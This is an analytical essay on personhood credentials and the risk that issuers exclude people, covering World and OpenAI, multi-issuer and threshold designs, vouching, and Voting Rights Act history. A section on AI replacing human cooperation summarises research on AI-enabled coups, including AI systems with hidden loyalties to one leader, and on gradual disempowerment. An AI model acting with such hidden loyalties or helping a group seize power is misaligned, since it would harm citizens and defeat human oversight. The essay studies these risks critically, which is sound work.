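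AI agents could have a similar effect. Adler and colleagues apply the unravelling argument to them, reasoning that once people can vouch for their agents, an agent that nobody vouches for looks suspicious. Someone whose business runs on agents could then lose their livelihood if they lost their credential.

This may take a long time. Wilton (2025), who works on trust at the Internet Society, lists digital trust schemes going back to 1996 and calls it "sobering" how slowly people adopt and understand them. One of them, a banking consortium formed in 1999, spent more than half its effort deciding who would be liable when something went wrong. But a government that requires a credential can move faster than a consortium that has to persuade banks.

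### Premise 2: few bodies control issue or recognition

States already control identity papers, and a government that wants to cut someone off can cancel their passport, freeze their bank account or arrest them. Where services already demand legal identity, a personhood credential adds very little to the state's power. In China, a credential that the police couldn't trace would even reduce it. A credential adds a lot only where nobody asks for papers today, as on the bus-route forum. Requiring one there would give the state a veto it doesn't currently have.

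Storing credentials on people's phones doesn't remove this control. *The Decentralisation Paradox in Digital Identity* (2026) points out that governments remain the ultimate source of trust behind most digital wallets, which also tend to depend on secure hardware from a few suppliers.

Counting issuers can make a system look less concentrated than it is. *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* (2026) describes a community of services whose policy sets the test for which issuers to trust. A service that relies on the result has to accept the policy. A forum might therefore recognise forty issuers and still depend on one committee to choose them.

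The credential developer Manu Sporny sees less concentration among issuers than critics do. In an exchange quoted by Herman (2025), Sporny notes that more than fifty US jurisdictions issue driving licences, which is "hardly centralized". Sporny worries more about a proposal to move age checks into browsers and operating systems, because this would give a great deal of power to the few companies that make them. The point about browsers is persuasive, but the one about licences is weaker, because each agency is the only one serving its residents and Ines can't choose another unless she moves.

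A few bodies could easily come to control recognition, while control over issuing credentials may stay more spread out between countries than within them.

### Premise 3: selective use without effective resistance

The best technical objection to this premise is that the credentials protect privacy. Today a court order to a forum can often reveal the email address and network address behind an anonymous post. A forum that held only a nullifier would have less to hand over, so an issuer with bad intentions would know less than most governments do now.

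But that wouldn't protect people who criticise a government under their own names, as most of the Nicaraguans who lost their nationality did. Refusing to enrol may not be private either. *Clear Human Web* notes that an issuer's records would show who holds proofs of personhood. A state with access to those records could compare them with its population register and list everyone without one.

People can also refuse a credential together. This works best early, when a service that insisted on one would lose most of its users. Public opposition made the British government drop its compulsory digital ID for workers. Once 95% of people hold a credential, the other 5% hurt mainly themselves by refusing. A careful government can also keep the number of angry people small. If it cancels the credentials of 300 organisers in a country of 10 million adults, nearly everyone else can carry on as before,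 and the cancellations will deter some of them from becoming organisers.

*The Decentralisation Paradox in Digital Identity* warns that a malicious revocation could disrupt someone's access to many services and "effectively cut them off from society". This is a reasonable inference from how the systems work, but no personhood credential is yet important enough for its loss to have done this to anyone. People's ability to resist would depend less on cryptography than on courts, elections and the press. Indian judges made officials publish the names missing from Bihar's voter roll, but Nicaraguan judges helped strip people of their nationality.

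### Premise 4: AI replaces the cooperation of those excluded

Even harsh governments have usually needed something from the people they mistreated. Apartheid South Africa denied black workers the vote and used pass laws to control where they could live, but its mines and factories couldn't run without them. Strikes from 1973 onwards helped push the government to recognise black trade unions in 1979, seven years before it abolished the pass laws.

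Two works from 2025 discuss what happens if AI removes this need. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. Coup plotters have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse or reveal the plot, but an AI workforce might do neither. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties built into systems that other people rely on, and one group's exclusive access to the most capable AI. They consider coups by heads of AI companies as well as by heads of state.

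Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that could happen without anyone plotting it. States have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and obey the law day to day. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, governments would lose much of their reason to listen to their citizens.

Neither work makes an argument about personhood credentials, so applying them here is an inference. If the people who control an issuer no longer needed a large group's work, they could exclude that group with less harm to themselves. They would also need fewer people to carry out the exclusion. Part of the evidence against Louisiana's registrars came from a former registrar who testified about her instructions. If software decides who gets a credential, there may be no such witness, though there may be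 logs.

*Gradual Disempowerment* only partly fits the worry about issuers, because it describes the risk that humans in general will lose influence. In that scenario, the minister who controls the tax office could end up as powerless as Ines. The coup argument, in which a few people gain power over the rest, is a closer fit.

Kulveit and colleagues rely partly on a comparison with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their taxpayers. Political scientists disagree about how much such income hinders democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil didn't generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after about 1980, once governments rather than foreign companies controlled the revenue.

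Kuwait shows why a rentier state might want fewer citizens. Most of its revenue comes from oil, and it spends heavily on public jobs and subsidies for citizens, so it may save money each time it withdraws someone's citizenship. But Kuwait had oil wealth for decades before it began to withdraw citizenship on this scale, so oil can't be the whole explanation.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. Jedlička argues that every feedback loop in the account by Kulveit and colleagues makes matters worse, even though people have often organised against technologies they disliked. Expectations can also affect the outcome, as when a bank fails because customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect a credential to become compulsory may rush to get one, or they may campaign to stop it from becoming compulsory.

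This is a good reason to doubt any argument that today's credentials lead directly to permanent exclusion. But the objection is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protests, strikes and revolts. They argue that AI would make these less effective, because a state could predict unrest and stop it early, and striking workers would have less to withhold. Past resistance is weak evidence against their argument, since the resisters' labour was usually still worth something.

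This premise is also in tension with the need for the credential. Controlling who can take part gives an issuer the most power when human participation matters. A ruler whose economy, army and offices all ran on machines would have little to gain from controlling a forum or a vote. Excluded people would still suffer, perhaps terribly, but excluding them would no longer be what kept the ruler in power. Credentials therefore seem most dangerous during a transition in which AI can already do most people's work but votes, public opinion and claims on public money still decide who governs.

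### Premise 5: the advantage sustains itself

Suppose 52% of voters oppose the government and 48% support it. If the government excludes opponents who make up 5% of the electorate, the remaining voters favor it 48 to 47, and it wins with 50.5% of the vote. It can then write the next set of eligibility rules, and it has a strong incentive to keep the exclusions because the people they shut out can't vote against them.

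Louisiana's rules lasted in this way for more than sixty years, until federal law and officials overrode the state. Many of those shut out could not vote in the state, but they had allies outside it. A national government that controlled its own register would face no higher authority at home, although foreign pressure, a split among its leaders or an economic crisis might still bring it down.

Private credentials would be less durable, because they depend on services that can stop accepting them. An issuer with most of a country's users would be hard to replace quickly, so it would have time to delay or bargain, but it wouldn't have an army.

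### Seizing power and keeping it

In nearly all the historical cases, the people who used registration to exclude others already held power. White Democrats had retaken Louisiana by force two decades before they rewrote its voting rules, and a military government oversaw the exchange of identity cards in Myanmar. These cases show that a register can help rulers stay in power, but they provide much less evidence about whether someone who starts with only a register can gain power.

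Joseph Stalin's rise is the nearest example. When he became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, several rivals were better known, and the job was largely managing staff. But his office influenced the choice of local party secretaries. Those secretaries influenced which delegates went to party congresses, and the congresses elected the committee that kept Stalin in his post. The historian Robert Daniels called this a "circular flow of power". Others, including James Harris, think local secretaries backed Stalin mainly because he protected their jobs, and that his office had too much work to build a personal following. On either account, he had the advantage of working inside a party that already controlled the state.

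If an issuer's credential holders elected the people who run it, whoever managed enrolment could shape the electorate that votes on them, by refusing to enrol opponents or by issuing credentials to invented supporters. World has spoken of democratic governance for its system, and enrolment is the part of such a plan that most needs an independent check.

A government agency starts with legal authority but can't easily turn it against its superiors. A minister can cut its budget or dismiss its director, and would notice if the agency cancelled the minister's credential. The agency could gain more power by quietly favouring one party in a close election, because the winners would be indebted to it.

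A company has no police or courts, and regulators can order it to close, as several have done with World. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026) reports that World planned to verify a billion people and had reached less than 2% of that by April. In June Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, began laying off staff. Several executives had already left, including those responsible for security and for privacy. Such a company seems very unlikely to take over a country by issuing credentials.

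To gain lasting concentrated power, an issuer would need a partner with powers it lacks. A government could require the issuer's credential for payments or votes, and an AI company could require it for services that people already depend on.

### World and OpenAI

Sam Altman runs OpenAI and chairs Tools for Humanity, which he co-founded. The privacy researcher Elizabeth Renieris made the standard complaint to Fortune (2023): "One Altman entity manufactures a problem, and the other sells a solution". Fortune also cited a source who said Altman had no day-to-day role at Tools for Humanity.

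Altman has openly linked the two. In TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now*, he says that "we needed some way for identifying, authenticating humans in the age of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *OpenAI's Altman pitches own product as privacy solution for new AI tools* (Miller and Whitford, 2025) describes him recommending World to a large gathering of privacy professionals while discussing the risks of AI agents. According to IAPP, which organised the event, Altman responded to concerns about iris scans by saying that people need time to get comfortable with new technology.

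Trevor Traina, chief business officer of Tools for Humanity, argues in Benzinga's *Sam Altman Builds AI Trust Problems and Solutions at Once* (2026) that the situation is "the absolute opposite" of a conflict. He says Altman saw a problem coming and helped to build a remedy, an open protocol that any company can use. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, replies in the same article that having one person behind both the problem and the remedy "is going to make people distrust the solution".

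The weakest version of the complaint is that OpenAI manufactured the problem of fake accounts. Many companies build models that can pass as people, so the problem would exist without OpenAI. The two companies have also hardly acted as if they were planning a monopoly together. Three OpenAI employees helped write *Personhood credentials*, which opposes a single issuer and recommends several.

A more serious worry is that OpenAI could make World important very quickly. World's main weakness is that few services need its credential, while OpenAI's products have many times more users than World has verified. The News, reprinting a Forbes report from January 2026, says that a team of fewer than ten people at OpenAI was developing a social network and had considered requiring proof of personhood through Apple's Face ID or World's Orb. Biometric Update doubted that this was significant, and considering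 a requirement doesn't mean OpenAI will adopt it. But the report shows how easily OpenAI's products could come to require World's credential. OpenAI could also require a World ID from anyone who wants its agents to book or buy things.

Traina's reply only partly answers this. An open protocol lets OpenAI's competitors accept World IDs on the same terms, but it doesn't let them decide who can get one, where the Orbs go or what happens after a wrongful refusal. If one person had strong influence over a leading AI company, a widely used credential and a future basic income tied to it, several of the five premises would be closer to holding at once. This combination is hypothetical at present, and World's slow growth makes the concern less pressing.

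OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects the filing to bring closer scrutiny of OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has invested. US rules generally require a company to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which an executive or director has a material interest. An arrangement that involved no payment, such as OpenAI accepting World IDs for free, might be harder to find in the accounts.

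### What would happen without credentials

Adler and colleagues expect that services not using personhood credentials will either go without an effective check or demand legal identity. It is fair to compare the credentials with those alternatives, but not with an internet where everyone speaks freely and nobody is fake.

| | No effective check | Legal identity checks | Personhood credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
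| **Can one party pose as a crowd?** | Yes, for the cost of running AI agents | Only with stolen, rented or invented identities | Only with stolen, rented or invented credentials, which are harder to trace |
| **Who can shut someone out?** | Each platform, from its own service | States, and companies that check documents | Issuers, and whoever decides which issuers count |
| **Can a person return after a wrongful ban?** | Usually, with a new account | Rarely | Only with another credential |
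| **Who can connect posts with a name?** | Often advertisers and the police | The platform, and any state that can compel it | Nobody through the credential, but other tracking still works |
| **What about people without papers?** | They can join, but others may not trust them | Most can't take part | It depends on what evidence issuers accept |
| **Who gains the most power?** | Whoever runs the most convincing agents | States and large platforms | Issuers and list keepers |

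Doing nothing can concentrate power too. If one company or government had much better AI than everyone else, it could fill public debate with fake people and make its own view look like the majority's. It could do this without a register, and nobody could appeal against it. Adler and colleagues also expect people to start distrusting strangers online by default, which could hurt some groups more than others. Established names and old accounts would gain from this distrust, as would large platforms, which have years of data on how their real users behave.

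Legal identity checks would deal with most of those fake people, but they would give the state the power both to exclude people and to watch them. A personhood credential from the same state would give it roughly the same power to exclude and much less power to watch. The credential is therefore clearly the better choice where a service would otherwise demand a passport. But if the service could manage without any check, the credential adds a new way to shut people out, and it should have to prevent a lot of fraud to justify that.

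This comparison assumes that credentials would replace identity checks, which may not happen. Adler and colleagues warn that if credentials are inconvenient, companies may steer people towards easier options with less privacy. If abuse continues among verified accounts, people may also feel pressure to reveal more about themselves to prove they are trustworthy. A forum could then ask for both a credential and a name, combining the disadvantages of the last two columns.

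### Signs to watch for

The most important early sign would be a basic income, a public vote or a widely used AI agent available only to holders of one particular credential. It would be reassuring if services kept another way in, such as a telephone line that staff answer, and people without credentials used it. Outsiders could test this by trying each year to open a bank account, claim a benefit and join a large platform without a credential.

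We would learn more from how issuers treat refused applicants than from their published principles. If most people who appealed successfully got their access back within days, an issuer would have trouble using refusals against people. A cluster of refusals among journalists or opposition candidates would be alarming even if each had a technical explanation. A change in the eligibility rules shortly before an election would also be alarming.

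For World, the warning sign would be OpenAI requiring World's credential or giving verified users better access to AI. Concern should fall if OpenAI accepted competing credentials on equal terms, or if Altman gave up his position at one of the two companies.

Signs that AI is replacing people's cooperation will mostly appear outside identity systems. They include a falling share of tax revenue from wages, police and military units that need few human members, and government offices that can refuse requests without an official's approval. If these signs appeared in a country where one state credential was already necessary for daily life, the case for keeping other ways to take part would be urgent, because the people left out would have little else to bargain with.

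## Designs with several issuers

A second issuer is the simplest alternative for people whom the first one refuses. If the tax office refuses Ines, she could enrol with a bank, a university or World and join the forum with that credential. But someone whom both issuers accept could open two accounts, so having several issuers weakens the protection that makes credentials useful.

### Between unlimited credentials and a monopoly

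Adler and colleagues reach their recommendation by comparing two extremes. At one extreme, issuers would give people as many credentials as they wanted. Issuers would then have no duplicates to look for, so they could enrol people without collecting sensitive data, and losing a credential would hardly matter. But a spammer whom the forum had banned could return within minutes, and honest newcomers would suffer too. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's finding that a community has to distrust all newcomers when people can freely replace their names.

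At the other extreme, a single issuer gives each person one credential. Spammers who are cut off can't return, but neither can anyone the issuer cuts off wrongly, and no competitor pushes the issuer to improve. Adler and colleagues prefer a middle option that lets each person get a few credentials. They concede that three per person may not be ideal for stopping deception, but consider it far easier to manage than a hundred.

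Having several issuers makes people more willing to rent out a credential. If Ines has three credentials, she can rent out two and still post on the forum with the third.

### The ceiling on accounts per person

*Clear Human Web* gives a formula for how many identities one person can have at one service:

N ≤ Σkᵢ

Here N is the number of identities during one epoch, kᵢ is the number that issuer i allows each person, and the sum covers every issuer the service accepts. With three issuers that each allow one, nobody can have more than three accounts. If one of them allows 50 instead, the limit rises to 52, so one lenient issuer can largely undo the stricter limits of the others.

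The formula assumes that every issuer is honest and that each person enrols only once with each issuer. Today's EU wallets don't enforce the limit on enrolment. Porcelli adds that one phone may hold more than one wallet, each with its own pseudonyms.

The ceiling also applies only within a single epoch. If Ines's secrets change every month and the forum checks credentials only when people join, she could open three accounts each month and have 36 by the end of the year. The forum can prevent this by asking existing members for fresh proof each epoch, but it then needs some way to carry their accounts over.

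The formula also doesn't limit how many accounts a buyer of credentials can control. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the guarantees of such systems hold only if people can't resell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them. Someone who rents all the credentials of 1,000 people could have 3,000 accounts.

Three accounts per person may be harmless on a forum but could change the result of a close vote. In the earlier example of a national vote, "yes" led by 120,000 votes out of 6 million. If 60,001 of the "no" voters, about one in fifty, had each voted three times, "no" would have won, and none of them would have needed a false credential.

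### Why independent evidence matters more than the number of issuers

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, everyone applies to three issuers, and each issuer refuses 5% of them. If the refusals are independent, the chance that all three refuse a given person is 0.05³, or one in 8,000, so 1,250 people end up with no credential. A single issuer would have left 500,000 without one.

Suppose that all three issuers require the same document and 4% of the population lack it. Each issuer still refuses 5% overall, but the 400,000 people without the document can't get a credential from any of them. All three issuers also refuse about eleven other people by chance. Each person can have at most three accounts in both cases, so the shared document makes the system far less inclusive without making multiple accounts any harder to get.

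Adding a fourth issuer that requires the document would hardly reduce the 400,000 people left out. A fourth issuer that relied on different evidence, and refused 5% of these people, would reduce the number to about 20,000. Two issuers with independent evidence do better than three that require the same document, because they leave out about 25,000 people and limit each person to only two accounts. The number of independent roots of trust therefore matters most.

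A bank, a phone company and a university probably all ask new customers or students for a passport or national ID, so all three could refuse someone who has neither. World's iris scan is more independent, because it needs no document. Issuers that rely on different evidence may still refuse the same people, since someone who is poor or lives far from a city is more likely to lack a passport, live far from an Orb and have a phone that can't run the app. Suppose each issuer refuses 41% of the poorest tenth of the population and 1% of everyone else, which again averages 5%. Even if refusals are independent within each group, every issuer refuses the same 69,000 or so people, 55 times as many as in the first calculation.

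Shared evidence also helps attackers. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) study defences that require a resource, such as a phone number, for each identity. When one phone number can verify several accounts, an attacker pays for it once and spreads the cost across them. Using published prices, they calculate that assuming one number per account overstates an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

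The same reasoning should apply to issuers that accept the same document. If a forged passport costs €1,000 and each enrolment costs €10, an attacker can get three credentials for €1,030 if all three issuers accept the same passport, compared with €3,030 if each credential needs a separate forgery. If the issuers required independent evidence, the attacker might also have to fool an iris scanner and find people willing to lie.

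### What a second identity should cost

Adler and colleagues want a fixed limit on the number of identities each person can have, but Buterin objects to any limit that is publicly known. If everybody has five identities, a border officer can demand to see all five. Buterin also wants people to have spare identities, because pseudonyms easily fail to hide who is using them. 33 yes-or-no facts are enough to single out one person in the world, and AI can infer many of these from someone's choice of words, topics and posting times.

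Buterin proposes instead that N identities should cost about N². His argument starts with a vote in which people can buy influence. If Ana has ten times as much money as Ben, she can buy ten times as many votes. She also has ten times as much at stake in the result, so each vote is worth ten times as much to her. She therefore gains a hundred times as much from buying votes as Ben does. To offset this, the cost has to grow with the square of the number of identities.

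If N identities cost €N², one costs €1 and three cost €9, which someone who needs pseudonyms for work or safety could perhaps afford. But 200,000 identities would cost €40 billion, compared with €200,000 at €1 each. Buterin would make the first identity free when identities are used to give everyone a small payment or service.

An issuer could not enforce such a price list just by publishing it. To charge Ana more for her tenth identity, the issuer has to know that she already owns nine, which is what a credential is meant to establish. She could also pay 200,000 people to get one identity each, which would bring the cost back to €200,000 plus whatever she paid them.

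Buterin therefore treats N² as an ideal and looks for systems that come close to it. He proposes "pluralistic identity", in which no person, institution or platform dominates as an issuer. In the explicit form, people prove who they are through statements from others in their community, who have been verified in the same way. Circles, which builds a network of such statements, is an example. The implicit form is roughly what exists today, when an app accepts logins from Google, Twitter or a government because no single provider has all the app's users.

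In the implicit form, each extra identity requires another kind of ID. Most people have a few kinds and could get another with some trouble, but each one is harder to get than the last. Buterin thinks the effort of getting N IDs rises faster than N², but gives no measurements. The effort also varies greatly between people. A dual citizen may get a second identity with no extra effort, as Buterin acknowledges, while a stateless person may struggle to get a first.

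Human Passport (formerly Gitcoin Passport) puts the idea into practice by combining many weak signals, such as accounts on other websites, into a single score. IPTF reports that some funding programmes already use it to screen out fake applicants. A person can make up for one missing signal with others, so no single issuer is essential. But whoever decides how many points each signal earns can still put a group at a disadvantage, and AI agents can easily collect many weak signals.

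### When several bodies have to sign

In the designs described so far, issuers work in parallel, and a person needs only one of them to accept their application. In threshold issuance, several bodies must sign the same credential. *Differential Trust* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which n bodies each hold a share of one signing key and any t of them can issue a credential together.

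The shares come from a technique called Shamir's secret sharing. If the secret key is 7, the designer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 3 at each step. One body receives the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and another (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7, but one point doesn't, because a line through it could cross the axis at any value. To require three bodies instead of two, the designer uses a curve that takes three points to determine. In real systems, each body signs with its own share and the holder's phone combines the results, so the bodies don't reassemble the key.

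If a credential needs signatures from t of n bodies, creating a false person takes collusion among t of them, and blocking a real person takes refusals from n − t + 1, since fewer than t are then left to sign. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so each additional signature required makes false credentials harder to issue and a veto easier. The table shows this for five bodies. The last column assumes that each body independently refuses 5% of applicants.

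| Signatures needed | Bodies needed to invent a person | Refusals that block a person | People blocked out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 300 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 11,600 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 226,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 2.26 million |

A government that wanted to exclude its critics might welcome a rule that all five issuers must sign, because it would need to control only one of them. It could present the rule as a protection against fraud. Requiring three of the five to sign is a reasonable compromise. It also helps enforce the credential limit, because any two groups of three share at least one issuer, who could notice that Ines had applied before. If only two had to sign, she could apply to one pair and then to another pair with no issuer in common.

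Li and colleagues want to give some issuers more weight than others and let the weights change from one epoch to the next. The service sets a minimum total weight, and the holder proves that the issuers who signed reach it. In their tests, showing a credential combined from 128 issuers took about 11 milliseconds, so computation is no obstacle. But weights can bring back a monopoly. Suppose one issuer has a weight of 4, three others have 1 each, and a service requires 5. The large issuer can't admit anyone alone, but it can block everyone, because the others add up to only 3.

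The paper leaves open how to choose the weights. Its main example is a blockchain where authority depends on how much money each participant has staked. If a personhood credential used the same rule, the largest investors would have the most say over who counted as a person.

Services can get much of the benefit of threshold issuance from parallel issuers by requiring two credentials. Suppose the forum accepts three issuers, requires credentials from any two of them, and records both nullifiers. Each person gets only one account, because a second would require two more credentials and only one is left. A corrupt issuer can't invent voters on its own, though it could help a real accomplice get a second account. But in the independent example, 72,500 people would be unable to join, compared with 1,250 if one credential were enough.

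### Hiding which issuer signed

If a refugee agency issues credentials, its name could identify the holders as refugees to every service they use. Issuer hiding prevents this by letting Ines's phone prove that one of the issuers the forum accepts has signed her credential, without revealing which, much as it hid her own key among those on the tax office's list. Li and colleagues' design includes issuer hiding, but *Clear Human Web* notes that a technical specification for EU wallets leaves it out of scope.

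Issuer hiding also stops a service from secretly treating one issuer's holders better than another's. But this protection depends on the list of accepted issuers. A service that accepted only the refugee agency would learn where every visitor had enrolled, and one that asked for proof against several different lists could narrow down which issuer a visitor had used. Phones could be set to respond only if the service used the same published list for everyone.

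Hiding which issuer signed a credential also makes a bad issuer harder to find. If thousands of fake accounts joined the forum, its operators couldn't see which issuer had signed for them. They could stop accepting issuers, one at a time, until the fakes stopped arriving, but each attempt would also shut out honest people.

### Vouching and pseudonym parties

Vouching and in-person gatherings are valuable as second roots of trust because neither has to rely on state documents. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (Isenmann, 2025) tests how well vouching resists a group of cheats in Ğ1, a community currency that regularly creates new money for every member. Five existing members must vouch for each newcomer, and nobody may vouch for more than 100 people. A newcomer must also be within five steps of at least 80% of the network's well-connected members.

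In theory, five cheats could create about 20 billion fake members, but only if every well-connected member had vouched for all five. Isenmann therefore simulated attacks by 100,000 random groups of five on Ğ1's real network of 2,590 members in April 2020. A typical group could add about 100 fakes, or nearly 4% of the enlarged network. A few groups could add about 1,500, or 37%.

The simulation does not fully support Isenmann's conclusion that the rules can prevent large attacks, because the simulated cheats followed a simple plan that Isenmann calls "not efficient at all". A real attacker could also recruit well-connected members instead of choosing at random. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out Ğ1's rule that a member can vouch only once every five days. At that rate, five people would take over a year to vouch for 100 fakes, although the fakes could eventually start vouching for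 each other.

Rules that slow down cheats also slow down honest newcomers, because the software can't distinguish five friends vouching for real people from five friends vouching for invented ones. Other systems look for suspicious patterns in the whole network. They start from people known to be honest and follow short random paths from one acquaintance to the next. If few real people have vouched for fakes, these paths seldom reach the fakes. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work showing that attacks at the edge of a network can defeat some of these methods.

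A group of refugees who know mainly each other could look much like a cluster of fake identities. Whoever chooses the trusted starting points has some of an issuer's power, since people close to those points will find it easier to be accepted.

Buterin would like projects that verify one identity per person to supply millions of starting points for vouching networks. This would help with the networks' main problem, growing large enough to be useful. But the networks would also have the same gaps in coverage as the original issuer, unless they made a special effort to reach people whom that issuer had refused.

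**Pseudonym parties**, which Ford and Strauss proposed in 2008, do not require people to have documents or friends who can vouch for them. The events all start at the same hour, the organisers close the doors, and each person receives one token on the way out. Encointer, another community currency, randomly assigns people to small groups that meet simultaneously and confirm who came. The random assignment makes it harder for a group of friends to vouch for absent members.

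People who lack papers can attend, so these events complement passports well. But anyone who works nights, looks after a child or is in hospital at that hour misses the event and may have to wait months for the next one. Organisers could hand out extra tokens unless observers from elsewhere counted the people in the room. The police could photograph everyone who came. As with Idena's puzzles, someone could pay people to attend and hand over their tokens.

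### When services accept only one issuer

All these designs assume that services accept several issuers, which they may have little reason to do. Suppose 97% of the forum's members already hold one issuer's credential. Accepting another would bring in at most the remaining 3%, and would let many of the 97% open second accounts. Buterin regards this as the biggest risk of identity projects that try to be universal. Once nearly everyone has one form of ID, a service can realistically demand it as the only way to log in.

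Adler and colleagues recognise that services must weigh stricter limits against giving people a choice. The pressure to accept only one issuer is greatest where exclusion does the most harm. A news site can tolerate three accounts per reader, but an organisation that runs a vote or pays a basic income has a strong reason to want exactly one identity per person. Having several issuers could therefore be a good safeguard for news sites but fail for benefits.

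Adler and colleagues suggest choosing issuers that enrol different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Hardly anyone could then get two credentials, so a service could accept credentials from both and still have nearly one account per person. But each resident would have only one issuer to apply to, as with US driving licences. Ines's choice depends on how many issuers would enrol her and have their credentials accepted where she needs them.

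Users may not demand a choice of issuer either. In October 2024, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, for a study also called *Personhood Credentials*. The participants disagreed about whether there should be one issuer or several. The paper identifies three who preferred one and three who preferred several, but doesn't give a count for all 23. One participant who wanted a single issuer thought it should be the government, because involving other organisations would complicate matters. Supporters of several issuers wanted to spread power and make misuse easier to notice.

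The study was small, and 87% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree. All of them had used services that made them prove who they were. The study is useful for understanding people's reasons, but it can't show what most people want, let alone what people who fail such checks want.

### When issuers compare their records

Issuers could lower the limit from three accounts to one by checking whether an applicant already has a credential from another issuer. Adler and colleagues suggest this might be possible where issuers rely on the same evidence, such as a state ID card. The tax office and a bank could make this check without showing each other their lists.

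The tax office and the bank first convert each card number into another number, h, by a fixed rule. Publishing h would be unsafe, because a computer could try every nine-digit card number within minutes. So for each card on its list, the tax office raises h to a secret power a, and the bank raises the result to its own secret power b. For cards on the bank's list, the bank goes first and the tax office second. Both orders give the same result for the same card, so the two issuers can find matches without learning the card numbers that don't match.

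Issuers can compare records to find duplicate enrolments only if they use the same kind of evidence. A passport number can't show that the same person has enrolled elsewhere with an iris scan. Using different kinds of evidence protects people from being refused everywhere, but it makes duplicates hard to detect. A country can have three very different issuers and accept that some people will have three accounts, or it can have every issuer check the same document and exclude people who lack it. Requiring credentials from two of the three issuers is one way to avoid this choice, but it excludes more people than accepting a credential from any one of them.

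A duplicate check can also stop someone who loses one issuer's credential from getting another. If the tax office revokes Ines's credential but leaves her on its list, the bank will refuse her because she appears to have a credential already. The check should cover only credentials that still work. A duplicate check also links the bank to the government's system, which some people may have chosen the bank to avoid.

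Sharing lists of refused applicants would be much worse. In the example with independent refusals, 1,250 people out of 10 million are refused by all three issuers. If each issuer also rejects anyone the others have refused, about 1.43 million people get no credential, nearly three times as many as one issuer would have turned away. Well-meaning people could push for such lists. One of Ide and Sharma's participants, who favoured several issuers, wanted them to keep their records "in sync together" so that they would notice misuse.

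Maleki and colleagues' analysis supports limiting reuse, rather than raising fees, to stop people from enrolling more than once. Capping the number of identities that one phone number or document can support can remove the attacker's saving without charging someone who wants only one identity. A higher passport fee could burden honest applicants more than an attacker who spreads the cost over many accounts.

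### The weakest issuer

A parallel system shuts someone out only if every issuer refuses them, but one bad issuer is enough to let fake people in. If each of three issuers has a 5% chance of a serious security failure in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure that year is about 14%. When an issuer fails, the ceiling no longer holds at any site that accepts its credentials.

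Competition among issuers could weaken their checks. People will often prefer the issuer with the quickest process, and some will look for one that allows more than one credential. Services want careful checks, so whoever maintains the list of accepted issuers has to exclude careless ones without also excluding those that serve people with unusual papers. This is hard because an issuer that accepts an elder's word may look, from the outside, much like one that hardly checks.

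A service can trust an issuer partially. The forum could let people with credentials from a new issuer post but not vote until an auditor had examined the issuer's records. This would limit the damage from false credentials, but it could turn refugees and other newcomers into second-class members. With issuer hiding, the forum could apply this rule only if the proof revealed which group the issuer belonged to.

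Having several issuers does make a bad one easier to remove, because some of its holders already have a credential from another issuer. The forum could prepare for this by letting Ines attach a spare credential to her existing account. It would record both nullifiers, so she couldn't use the spare to open a second account. If the tax office later refused to renew her credential, or the forum stopped accepting the tax office's credentials, she could keep her account and her reputation by proving that she still held the spare.

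## Laws and institutions that have limited registrars

A spare credential helps Ines only if at least one issuer has to treat her fairly. Cryptography can't make an office accept a school certificate or answer a complaint, so much depends on the law. Several countries have tried to restrain the people who control registration, and the attempt that worked best took many of the decisions away from them.

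### The Voting Rights Act

Before 1965 the US government fought discriminatory registrars one lawsuit at a time. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in her dissent in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) that preparing a case could take 6,000 hours of work on registration records. Officials who lost sometimes switched to a test that the court order didn't cover, or closed the registration office so that nobody new could register.

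The Voting Rights Act of 1965 applied to whole states and counties, without requiring proof against each registrar. It covered those that had used a literacy test or something similar in November 1964 and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted that year. Without naming any state, this formula covered Louisiana, Mississippi, four other Southern states and much of North Carolina. In these places the Act suspended the tests and let the federal government send its own examiners to register voters. Officials there also couldn't change a voting rule until they proved to the Attorney General or a court in Washington that the change was not discriminatory in purpose or effect, so delay now hurt the officials instead of the voters.

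In Mississippi, 6.7% of Black adults were registered to vote in March 1965 and 59.8% in September 1967, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Black voter registration in selected southern states*. By 2004, 76.1% were registered, slightly above the white rate. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (1968) credited the Voting Rights Act with a "great upsurge" in registration. Some of the rise would probably have happened without the Act, because poll taxes were ending and civil rights groups were running registration drives. But between 1965 and 1967, Black registration rose by an average of 28 percentage points in the six states the Act covered completely and 11 points in Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas, which it didn't cover. Those four states started with higher rates, so they had less room to improve.

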